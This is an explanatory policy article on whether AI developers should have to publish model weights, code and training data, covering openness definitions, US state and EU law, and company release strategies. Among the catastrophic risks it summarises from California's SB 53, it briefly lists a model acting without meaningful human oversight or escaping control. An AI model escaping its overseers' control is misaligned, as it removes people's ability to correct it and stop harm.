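# Should AI Companies Have to Publish Their Software and Model Weights?

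## What is published when an AI system is published?

Artificial intelligence companies train large models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and decide how much of each one to publish. Some publish nothing and sell access instead. Others put the model online, where anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and change it. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the company should make that decision. Publication lets outsiders check and reuse a system that may affect them, but it also gives the system to people who mean harm, and nobody can take it back from them.

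Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable models on their own servers, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3 for download. *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted Kimi K3 among the most powerful downloadable models yet.

### The parts of an AI system

A developer begins with a network full of random numbers and a large collection of text. A program feeds the text through the network, measures how badly the network predicts each next word, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many rounds, the numbers stop improving much, and the developer keeps them as the model's weights. A second, much shorter program, the inference code, loads the weights and runs a user's text through them to produce an answer.

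Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on new examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually costs far less than the original training.

| Part | What a person can do with it | What a person cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Load the weights and get answers | Run the model, short of rewriting the code from a description of the network |
| Weights | Run the model in private, fine-tune it, copy it | Use the model at all, except through its owner's service |
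| Training code | See how the developer prepared the data and trained the model; repeat the method on other data | Check the developer's account of the training |
| Training data | Search what the model learned from; retrain with some of it removed | Trace a behaviour back to its origin, or rebuild the model |
| Documentation | Learn the intended uses, test results and known faults | Judge the model without testing it from nothing |
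| Licence | Use, change and pass on the files lawfully | Know which uses might bring a lawsuit |

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a finer classification backed by the Linux Foundation, lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. "Open Model" covers the network's design, the final weights and some documentation. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, running and testing. "Open Science" adds the datasets and snapshots of the weights from earlier in training. A company can publish some of these components and withhold others. For this reason, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, describe openness as a matrix of components, each with its own degree of access, and argue that lawmakers are wrong to treat it as all or nothing.

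### One model, four releases

Suppose a company has trained a language model called Wren.

The company could sell Wren as a service, which would make it a closed model. Customers send text over the internet, and the company's machines run the model and return an answer. The company can filter requests, watch for abuse, fix faults for everybody at once, or replace Wren overnight with a different model under the same name. Customers can ask as many questions as they can pay for, but they see only the model's outputs. Some services also fine-tune a model on a customer's own data, though the company still keeps the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model that can be fine-tuned this way.

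It could instead post the weights under a restrictive licence, making Wren an open-weight model. A hospital could then run it without sending patient records to anyone, and a university could experiment on its internals. The licence would still set limits. Gabriel Toscano, a Duke University student who studied such terms for the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, found a Qwen licence with a limit on products with more than 100 million active users, and a Llama 4 clause against use in the European Union. Licences from DeepSeek and Grok refer to separate lists of acceptable uses, which the companies can rewrite later. It is doubtful how far such terms bind anyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

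A third option is to post the same weights under a standard permissive software licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. The files stay the same, but a competitor may now build a product on Wren, at any scale and for any purpose, without asking. Outsiders learn nothing more about how Wren was made.

Finally, the company could publish the weights together with the training data and the training code. Outsiders could then check whether Wren's training text included a given book or the questions from a test it passed. They could also remove part of the data, retrain the model and see what changes. In practice few will, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models at home, found that members routinely accept that they could never retrain a leading model, and see little practical value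 in the full training materials for most users. Retraining is more practical for smaller models, and the data is still useful to researchers who only want to search it.

### Why weights are not source code

Arguments for compulsory publication often rely on an analogy with software, where "publish the code" has a clear meaning. Programmers write source code in a language people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, a file that a machine can run but people can barely read. If a bank's loan program refuses everyone under 25, a programmer with the source code can find the line responsible and delete it.

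A model's weights contain no written rules for a reader to find. If a language model treats young applicants worse, the tendency results from a vast number of multiplications. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns. Looking at them all, at one per second, would take a person almost 89,000 years and still wouldn't explain the model's behavior. Researchers can learn a good deal about a model by experimenting on its weights, but that is closer to studying an organism than to reading a program.

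In that respect weights resemble a compiled program, but they are easier to change. Altering a compiled program without its source code is slow and difficult, whereas fine-tuning a downloaded model is routine. People can therefore run and modify weights while understanding little of what is in them.

Source code also lets outsiders verify a program by compiling it and checking that the result matches the distributed binary bit for bit, a practice called reproducible builds. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, explains why this check fails for AI. A model's weights depend on the code, the data, the training settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the supporting software and the particular chips. Someone who receives only the weights cannot confirm that they came from the training the developer describes. Even a release in the Open Science class does not guarantee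 that a second training run would produce identical weights. Hatta considers exact reproduction difficult but possible, and wants it to become the standard for open AI.

### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, issued version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To qualify, a system must be free for anyone to use for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share. Its developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information," meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

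The definition therefore does not require developers to release all their data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four kinds. Developers must share data that they may lawfully pass on. They must say where to get data that is publicly viewable, or that others can obtain or buy. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a matching set from its own patients. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing parts, unsuitable licences or both.

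Many free-software advocates think the Open Source AI Definition requires too little. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy's side of the movement that the public still cannot reproduce the process that built the system. The security expert Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that the training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN, pabs (2025), argued in *Back to basics* that free software tries to give a stranger the same access to a work as its author has, which is impossible without the data. Members of Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system, considered a *General Resolution* (2025) that would have barred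 models without their original training data from the main section of its archive, but its proposer withdrew it.

The Open Source Initiative argues that requiring developers to publish all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of medicine, because the law often allows developers to train on data but not to redistribute it. It adds that people who modify a trained model do not usually start from its data.

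The second answer is right about modification, since most people who modify a model start from the weights. It is of little help to someone who wants to find out why a model behaves as it does, who may need the data more than anything else in the release. Which definition is better depends on the purpose of openness. A law meant to spread the use of AI could require only the weights and a free licence, but a law meant to expose how companies build their systems would have to require more. Despite the force of the objection, Kühn was unsure whether fully public training data is the only acceptable answer and expected the question to take at least a decade to settle. The Initiative has reopened the discussion through its *Open Source AI Salons*, a series of meetings on the definition's future, and reported on the first in November 2026.

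Companies use the word "open" loosely. Critics accuse them of openwashing, which means using the good reputation of open source to promote a release that lacks the code, data or freedoms the term implies. In Toscano's survey of about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, nearly 60% of the models labelled open had no licence, so users could not tell what they were allowed to do. It is less clear whether the label deceives anyone. *Open AI in the Wild* found that the home users it studied knew what was missing from the models they ran, and it recommends more care in making the accusation. The label does more damage in legislation, where an exemption for "open source" could reward a company that has published only its weights.

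### Why nobody can undo a release

If the company that sells Wren as a service finds a dangerous fault, it can switch Wren off. Governments can also force the company to do so. In 2026, a US Commerce Department order made Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, according to Stanford HAI.

Once the weights are public, neither the company nor the government can switch the model off. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can delete their copies, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real obstacle for casual users. A determined person can still get a copy from someone who has already downloaded it. The company can publish a corrected Wren, but people who prefer the old one will keep it, and products built on the old one will have its faults until their makers update them. Safeguards that the company trained into the model offer limited protection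 because fine-tuning can remove them.

Training data raises a similar problem, because a private letter in a published dataset stays published.

A company that withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot undo a release. This is the main reason some people want proof of safety before a release. The argument is not conclusive, because waiting also harms those who would have used or examined the model, and thieves may copy the weights of a closed model. No such theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

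### Four different rules

People who argue about whether AI "should be open" often have different rules in mind. Under a **duty to publish**, Wren's company must release the model. Under a **default of publishing**, it must release Wren unless it can show a legally accepted reason to withhold it. Under **freedom to choose**, the company decides and doesn't have to explain its decision. Under **permission before publishing**, the company may keep Wren closed without giving a reason, but must get an authority's approval before it posts the weights.

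The rules differ most clearly when nobody can tell how dangerous Wren is. Under a strict duty to publish, the company must put it on the internet anyway. Under a default of publishing, the company must do the same if it cannot justify withholding Wren. Under a permission rule, Wren stays unpublished. If the company is free to choose, the outcome depends on its judgement and commercial interest.

Opposing limits on the publication of model weights is different from supporting a requirement to publish them. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter in 2026 against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. A company can oppose such restrictions while keeping its own best model closed. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open advanced models only after credible evidence that they can manage the risks, but this position would not require developers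 to open a model once that evidence exists.

A single statute could also combine different rules. It might require companies to publish documentation, let the makers of small models decide whether to publish the weights, and require companies to get permission before publishing the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability. Two milder obligations are easily confused with these rules. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information about a model, such as its safety plan, but not the model itself. A duty of advance notice, which the US administration has imposed for new releases, requires a company to tell the government about a planned release but does not by itself let the government block it.

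## Does any law require AI companies to publish their systems?

No general law in the United States, the European Union or China requires a private company to publish the code or weights of its AI models. Legislators instead require companies to publish safety plans, test summaries or descriptions of their training data, and to tell officials some things in confidence. The European Union also requires less paperwork from developers who release their models freely, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar incentives. Only public bodies have something close to a duty to publish, and it covers only software that they develop or commission.

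### Safety disclosure in three American states

Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. States acted before Congress. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow it. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data.

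| Law | What companies must publish | Maximum civil penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus the results of a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration in 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
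| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | None in the text | January 2026 |

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which it defines as developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (text archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

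Suppose that Wren, the imaginary language model, crosses the computing threshold, and that its maker earns $100 million a year. By the day it releases Wren, the company must post a transparency report. The report must include information that most companies would put in a product brochure anyway: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output Wren supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it.

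If the company earns $600 million, its report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The company must also publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it makes sure its staff follow the framework. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

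A company must produce the same documents whether it publishes Wren's weights or keeps them private, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That definition covers both a paid service and a free download. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before deployment, but the company still decides whether to deploy the model.

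SB 53's redaction rules make clear that it does not require companies to publish their models. Companies may redact their safety plans as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The weights of a closed model are usually among its owner's most valuable secrets, so requiring their publication would be inconsistent with letting companies protect trade secrets in a safety plan.

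The civil penalties are also modest. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish the required basic report faces no civil penalty under that clause.

### What New York and Illinois add

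New York passed a tougher law, then cut it back. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue test for large developers and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exempts universities in the state when they do academic research. It also requires large developers to file an ownership statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may add "reporting or publication requirements for information", so New York's disclosure duties could grow without another vote. Reading "information" to include a model's weights would be a stretch, especially as the bill defines "model weight" separately.

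Illinois goes further on independent checks. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

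The audit partly answers the complaint that disclosure laws let companies assess themselves. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The bill gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" but doesn't mention the weights, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on testing the model directly.

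Illinois, California and New York all treat model weights mainly as something to protect. A large developer's framework must cover its cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. The developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so these laws do require it to guard those weights against theft. Because the requirement covers only unreleased weights, a company is still free to publish them. Theft of a model's weights is a reportable safety incident in its own right only if it leads to death or injury.

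Much of the remaining information never reaches the public. Developers must report serious incidents to state officials within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. All three states exempt those reports from public-records requests. Large developers also send officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public gets an annual report with the names removed.

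Supporters see this as a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models. That capacity matters because a developer's own summary is weak evidence until somebody else can test it.

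### Training data in California

AB 2013 applies far more widely than the safety laws. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), it covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, whatever their size and whether or not they charge for it. It also applies to systems released as far back as January 2022. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so on a literal reading, a student who improves a downloaded model and posts the result for free must provide the same documentation as OpenAI.

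The developer must post a "high-level summary" with 12 items, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also state whether it used synthetic data, meaning artificial examples generated from real ones. California re-enacted the main section in 2025 while tidying its codes, without changing these duties (AGORA, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, 2025).

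A novelist could learn from such a summary that Wren's training data contained copyrighted books, and perhaps where the company got them. She would need the data itself or a searchable index to find out whether her own book was included, and AB 2013 doesn't require companies to publish either.

The law exempts only systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and national-security systems available only to federal bodies, so open-source developers are not exempt. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law does not define "high-level", has no compliance mechanism and makes no provision for trade secrets. A cautious company can disclose very little and argue that it has complied. Even so, xAI, the maker of Grok, sued in December 2025 to block the law.

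### How the European Union rewards openness

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, but they do not have to make any of these public.

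A developer can avoid preparing the documentation for regulators and the information for product-makers by releasing the model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that permit only research or require the largest users to ask for separate terms. A licence with a cap on users, like the Qwen one that Toscano found, would therefore probably not qualify.

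The EU exemption allows developers to keep their training data and training code secret, so it is easier to satisfy than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires the training code and detailed information about the data. According to the Act's preamble, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or about compliance with copyright law, so open developers must still publish the training summary and keep a copyright policy. This division is sensible because developers don't have to describe what outsiders can inspect for themselves, but still have to explain what the weights don't reveal.

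The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models owe all four basic duties, even if the model is open. They must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Some of this is harder for open developers because they cannot see how people use downloaded copies and may learn of incidents from news reports.

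The exemption is therefore a weak incentive to publish. It saves a smaller developer some paperwork but offers almost nothing to a company deciding whether to release a leading model, and that company has the most to lose commercially by giving the weights away.

The Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, even a closed one, in order to evaluate it. This includes access to source code. The Commission must keep what it learns confidential, so a company can be forced to give a regulator access to its system without having to give it to anyone else.

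### Exemptions for a different reason

Some other technology laws reduce open-source developers' duties because those developers cannot carry them out. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a California law that required operating system providers to collect users' ages and pass an age signal to apps. Apple can do that, but volunteers who distribute a version of Linux may have no user accounts. After developers complained, legislators excluded anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also excludes most open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

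Slater thinks open projects should still face some regulation, with each developer's duties matching what it knows and controls. On that view, an open developer could be excused from monitoring users it has no contact with, but it would still have to test the model before release and describe its training data, because it controls both.

### Bargains proposed in Congress

Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues introduced H.R. 8094 in March 2026. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for major models. AI companies had been asking for a single federal transparency standard in place of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Under the bill, developers would have to describe their training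 data, the computing power used, the model's known limitations and its results on standard tests, including how it handles risky questions about medicine, weapons or elections. They could redact information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law. Unlike the state safety laws, the bill doesn't list trade secrets as a ground for redaction.

It then exempts any "fully open-source model" from all of these rules, without defining the phrase. If posting the weights under a free licence is enough, a company could publish Wren's weights without disclosing its training data, which outsiders cannot recover from the weights. If the phrase requires the code and data as well, the public would lose much less from the exemption, though users would still go without the promised test results and the information on how the developer handles incidents.

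The rest of the bill favours the narrower reading. One of its tests for coverage is whether a model is downloaded more than 10 million times a month, which would have little purpose if every downloadable model were exempt. But developers shouldn't have to infer what the exemption covers from a download count, and the Commission or a court might interpret the exemption differently. Congress could settle the question by listing the components a developer must publish to qualify, as the EU did.

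Beyer has since moved towards stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that he is a sponsor of the draft SAFE AI Act, one of three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI companies from lawsuits in return for disclosure. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, concerns licensed professionals who use AI in their work. If a doctor asked Wren to check a dose and Wren's mistake hurt the patient, Wren's maker would be immune from a civil claim over the error, provided it had met the bill's conditions and had not been reckless or guilty of wilful misconduct.

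One of the bill's conditions is a public "model card" that describes the training data sources, test methods, performance and limitations. Another is a public "model specification", which includes the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation, any guiding document used in its training, and the guidance given to the people who rated its answers. The company could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Senator Lummis' office, presents the bill as relief for developers who face legal risk even when professionals use their tools responsibly.

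Outsiders would learn more from the specification about how a company wants its model to behave than from anything SB 53 requires. They could not check whether the model behaves that way, because the company could keep its weights and code private. A company that preferred secrecy could also turn down the bargain and accept the ordinary risk of being sued.

### China

China's main rules on generative AI do not require companies to publish model weights, though Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. During an inspection, officials can require the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling the data and how its algorithm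 works. Earlier rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to tell the public the basic principles and purpose of those systems, but not to publish the code.

China's government encourages open-source AI, but companies owe their legal duties mostly to the state and can meet them without publishing their models.

### When the developer is a public body

Governments have been more willing to order the publication of their own software. The usual argument is that taxpayers have already paid for it and other government offices should be able to reuse it. A 2016 White House policy required US federal agencies to release at least 20% of their new custom-made code as open source in a three-year pilot.

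In March 2024, a White House budget office memo, M-24-10, required federal agencies to release custom-developed code for AI applications in active use, expressly including models and their weights. An agency could withhold them if the law or a contract prevented release, or if release would create an identifiable risk to national security, privacy, public safety or the agency's own operations. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which also directs agencies to share custom AI code, models and weights. The SHARE IT Act of December 2024 requires agencies to share custom source code with one another so that they don't pay twice for the same program, but it gives the public no right to see the code.

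Article 9 of Switzerland's law on electronic government (EMBAG), in force since January 2024, requires federal authorities to publish the source code of software they develop or commission for their work. They may withhold it only to protect the rights of third parties or for security reasons. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the published code without paying a licence fee.

The Swiss article refers to source code and does not mention weights. This makes little difference for an ordinary program, but it could let an authority publish the short program that runs an AI model and withhold the model itself. A legislature copying the Swiss rule would do better to name the weights, as the American memo did. Either way, the rules cover only what public bodies make or commission, and an agency that pays for access to a company's closed model has no weights to release.

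## Why do companies publish or withhold models when the choice is theirs?

Companies publish a model when they expect to gain more from its wide use than from being its only seller. Whether they expect this depends on how they make money, and it can change within a few years. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have each published the weights of a strong model and later withheld a better one. Meanwhile, newer companies have published models good enough to compete with the best closed ones.

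### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given topic. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Over the next nine months, it released larger versions one at a time and watched for misuse. In November, it published the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

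In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an online service without releasing the weights. It said that the revenue would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who abused the model. Since both the commercial reason and the safety reason supported withholding the weights, outsiders could not tell how much each one counted.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a new family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on the message board 4chan, and after that anyone could get it. Meta still released Llama 2 in July for download by the public, including most businesses, and later published Llama 3 and Llama 4. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in an open letter in July 2024. He wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor's closed models, and he argued that Meta lost little by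 giving Llama away because selling access to models was not its business.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, then its best model, in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, and its results were close to those of OpenAI's o1, a closed model that cost far more to use. Within weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after testing how dangerous a hostile user could make them. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing its weights.

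### Meta changes course

Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, private when it introduced the model in April 2026. In September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3.

As promised, Meta posted the weights of version 1.2 on October 15, under the name Muse Spark Open, after giving the model extra safety training for the open release, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By then, version 1.3 had been out for six weeks. Three days before the open release, Meta had also launched its most capable models yet, which it offers to developers through its own service, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

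*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance. The same article notes that Zuckerberg recently suggested it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's treatment of Muse Wonder. The security concern may be sincere, since a more capable model can do more damage. But Meta now sells access to its models, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer holds for its best ones.

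The model's licence terms are also more restrictive than the word "open" suggests. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that any company earning more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence to use the model in its products. Those products must display the words "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of permitted uses, and the conditions also cover the text the model produces. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

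Kitson links the release to the European Union's exemption for open models. The revenue limit probably disqualifies the release, as a cap on users would. Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that Meta released in August under Apache 2.0, is more likely to qualify.

### Do companies publish only their second-best models?

By late 2026, people commonly described the industry as having settled on a compromise in which companies sell their best model and give away a weaker one. Most of the largest developers do this.

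| Developer | Leading models | Are those weights public? | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | No | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 | No | gpt-oss |
| Google | Gemini 4 | No | Gemma |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | No | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | No | Other Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | The Kimi K3 series |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Yes | The GLM series |

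Anthropic does not fit the description because it has published no open-weight models, not even weak ones. Moonshot AI is a more important exception. It started selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on November 5 and called the model Moonshot's flagship. Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3 in July, releasing the weights about ten days after launch.

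Kimi K3.1 Pro was also close to the best model anyone was selling. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58) but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (53 each). Moonshot, like any developer, may have a better model that it hasn't announced. But its published model outscores most of its rivals' closed ones, so the company isn't publishing only models that have fallen behind.

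Alibaba's practice has been uneven, and it has never had a firm policy of publishing its best model. It withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, and it launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 without publishing the weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presented the later decision as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. Qwen4-Max was not far ahead of the models people could already download, so such a lead was not Alibaba's reason for withholding it. On a test of working at a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1, which was available to download, scored 67.2.

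The compromise therefore applies to companies that already have a large business selling access. Companies still trying to build one often publish their best model. DeepSeek did so with R1, and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab entered the market in July 2026 by releasing its first model, Inkling, with open weights.

### Why a company gives a model away

Moonshot's situation in July shows why a company might publish a model that was very expensive to train. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. American export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the most advanced chips. In an interview for *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that publishing the weights lets a company use the computers "that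 other people have invested in and built up". A cloud company in Texas can run Kimi K3 on its own chips for its own customers. Moonshot gains influence and reputation from those customers without buying hardware, and it can still sell its own subscriptions.

Publishing can also weaken a competitor. If a free model does most of what a customer needs, the seller of a closed model has to cut its price or offer something clearly better. Publishing costs a company little if it makes its money elsewhere, as Meta did from advertising when it released Llama.

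Some companies publish models that make their other products more valuable. Nvidia publishes models and sells the chips that most people use to run them. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a developer who starts with its free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's machines to run it.

Programmers who learn a model, build tools for it and fix its faults save its developer work and are less likely to switch to another model. Lambert observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. Meta could therefore expect many people to use Muse Spark Open even though it was weaker than Kimi K3.

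Chinese developers also have a political reason to publish. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investment funds help cover the developers' losses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, a critic of China, describes a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Chan's more commercial explanation is compatible with this one, because a company short of chips would have reason to publish even if the government were indifferent, and official support makes the decision easier.

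### Why a company keeps a model

The simplest reason to withhold a model is to recover what it cost. Suppose that Wren's maker spends $300 million on training, and that running the model costs $1 for every million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If the company expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before Wren is out of date, it must charge at least $4 per million, $3 of which pays for the training. If it published the weights, another company could download them, charge $1.50 and take its customers while still making a profit, because that company would have no training to pay for.

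Moonshot has tried to solve this problem with its licence. Most people can use and change Kimi K3 freely, but Tencent Technology's *Kimi Asks Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% Share* explains that a company selling access to models must sign a separate agreement once it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot has been seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from services based on Kimi K3, though Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported in August that the talks were at an early stage. Tencent Technology also found that several independent hosts charged almost the same price as Moonshot, about $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. It found no evidence that Moonshot had set their prices, but hosts competing freely over a free model would probably undercut one another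 more.

Other Chinese companies are moving in the same direction. Alibaba reportedly planned to take a share of revenue from large commercial users of its next open-weight model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). These arrangements fall between publishing and withholding, because anyone can still download and study the model but a company that builds a big business on it has to pay.

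A company may also withhold weights to stop competitors from imitating its work. This protection is incomplete, because a competitor can ask a closed model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The House committee cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers distilling American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. A company with a closed model can at least look for suspicious accounts and block them, but it would have no way to stop distillation if people could run the model on their own computers.

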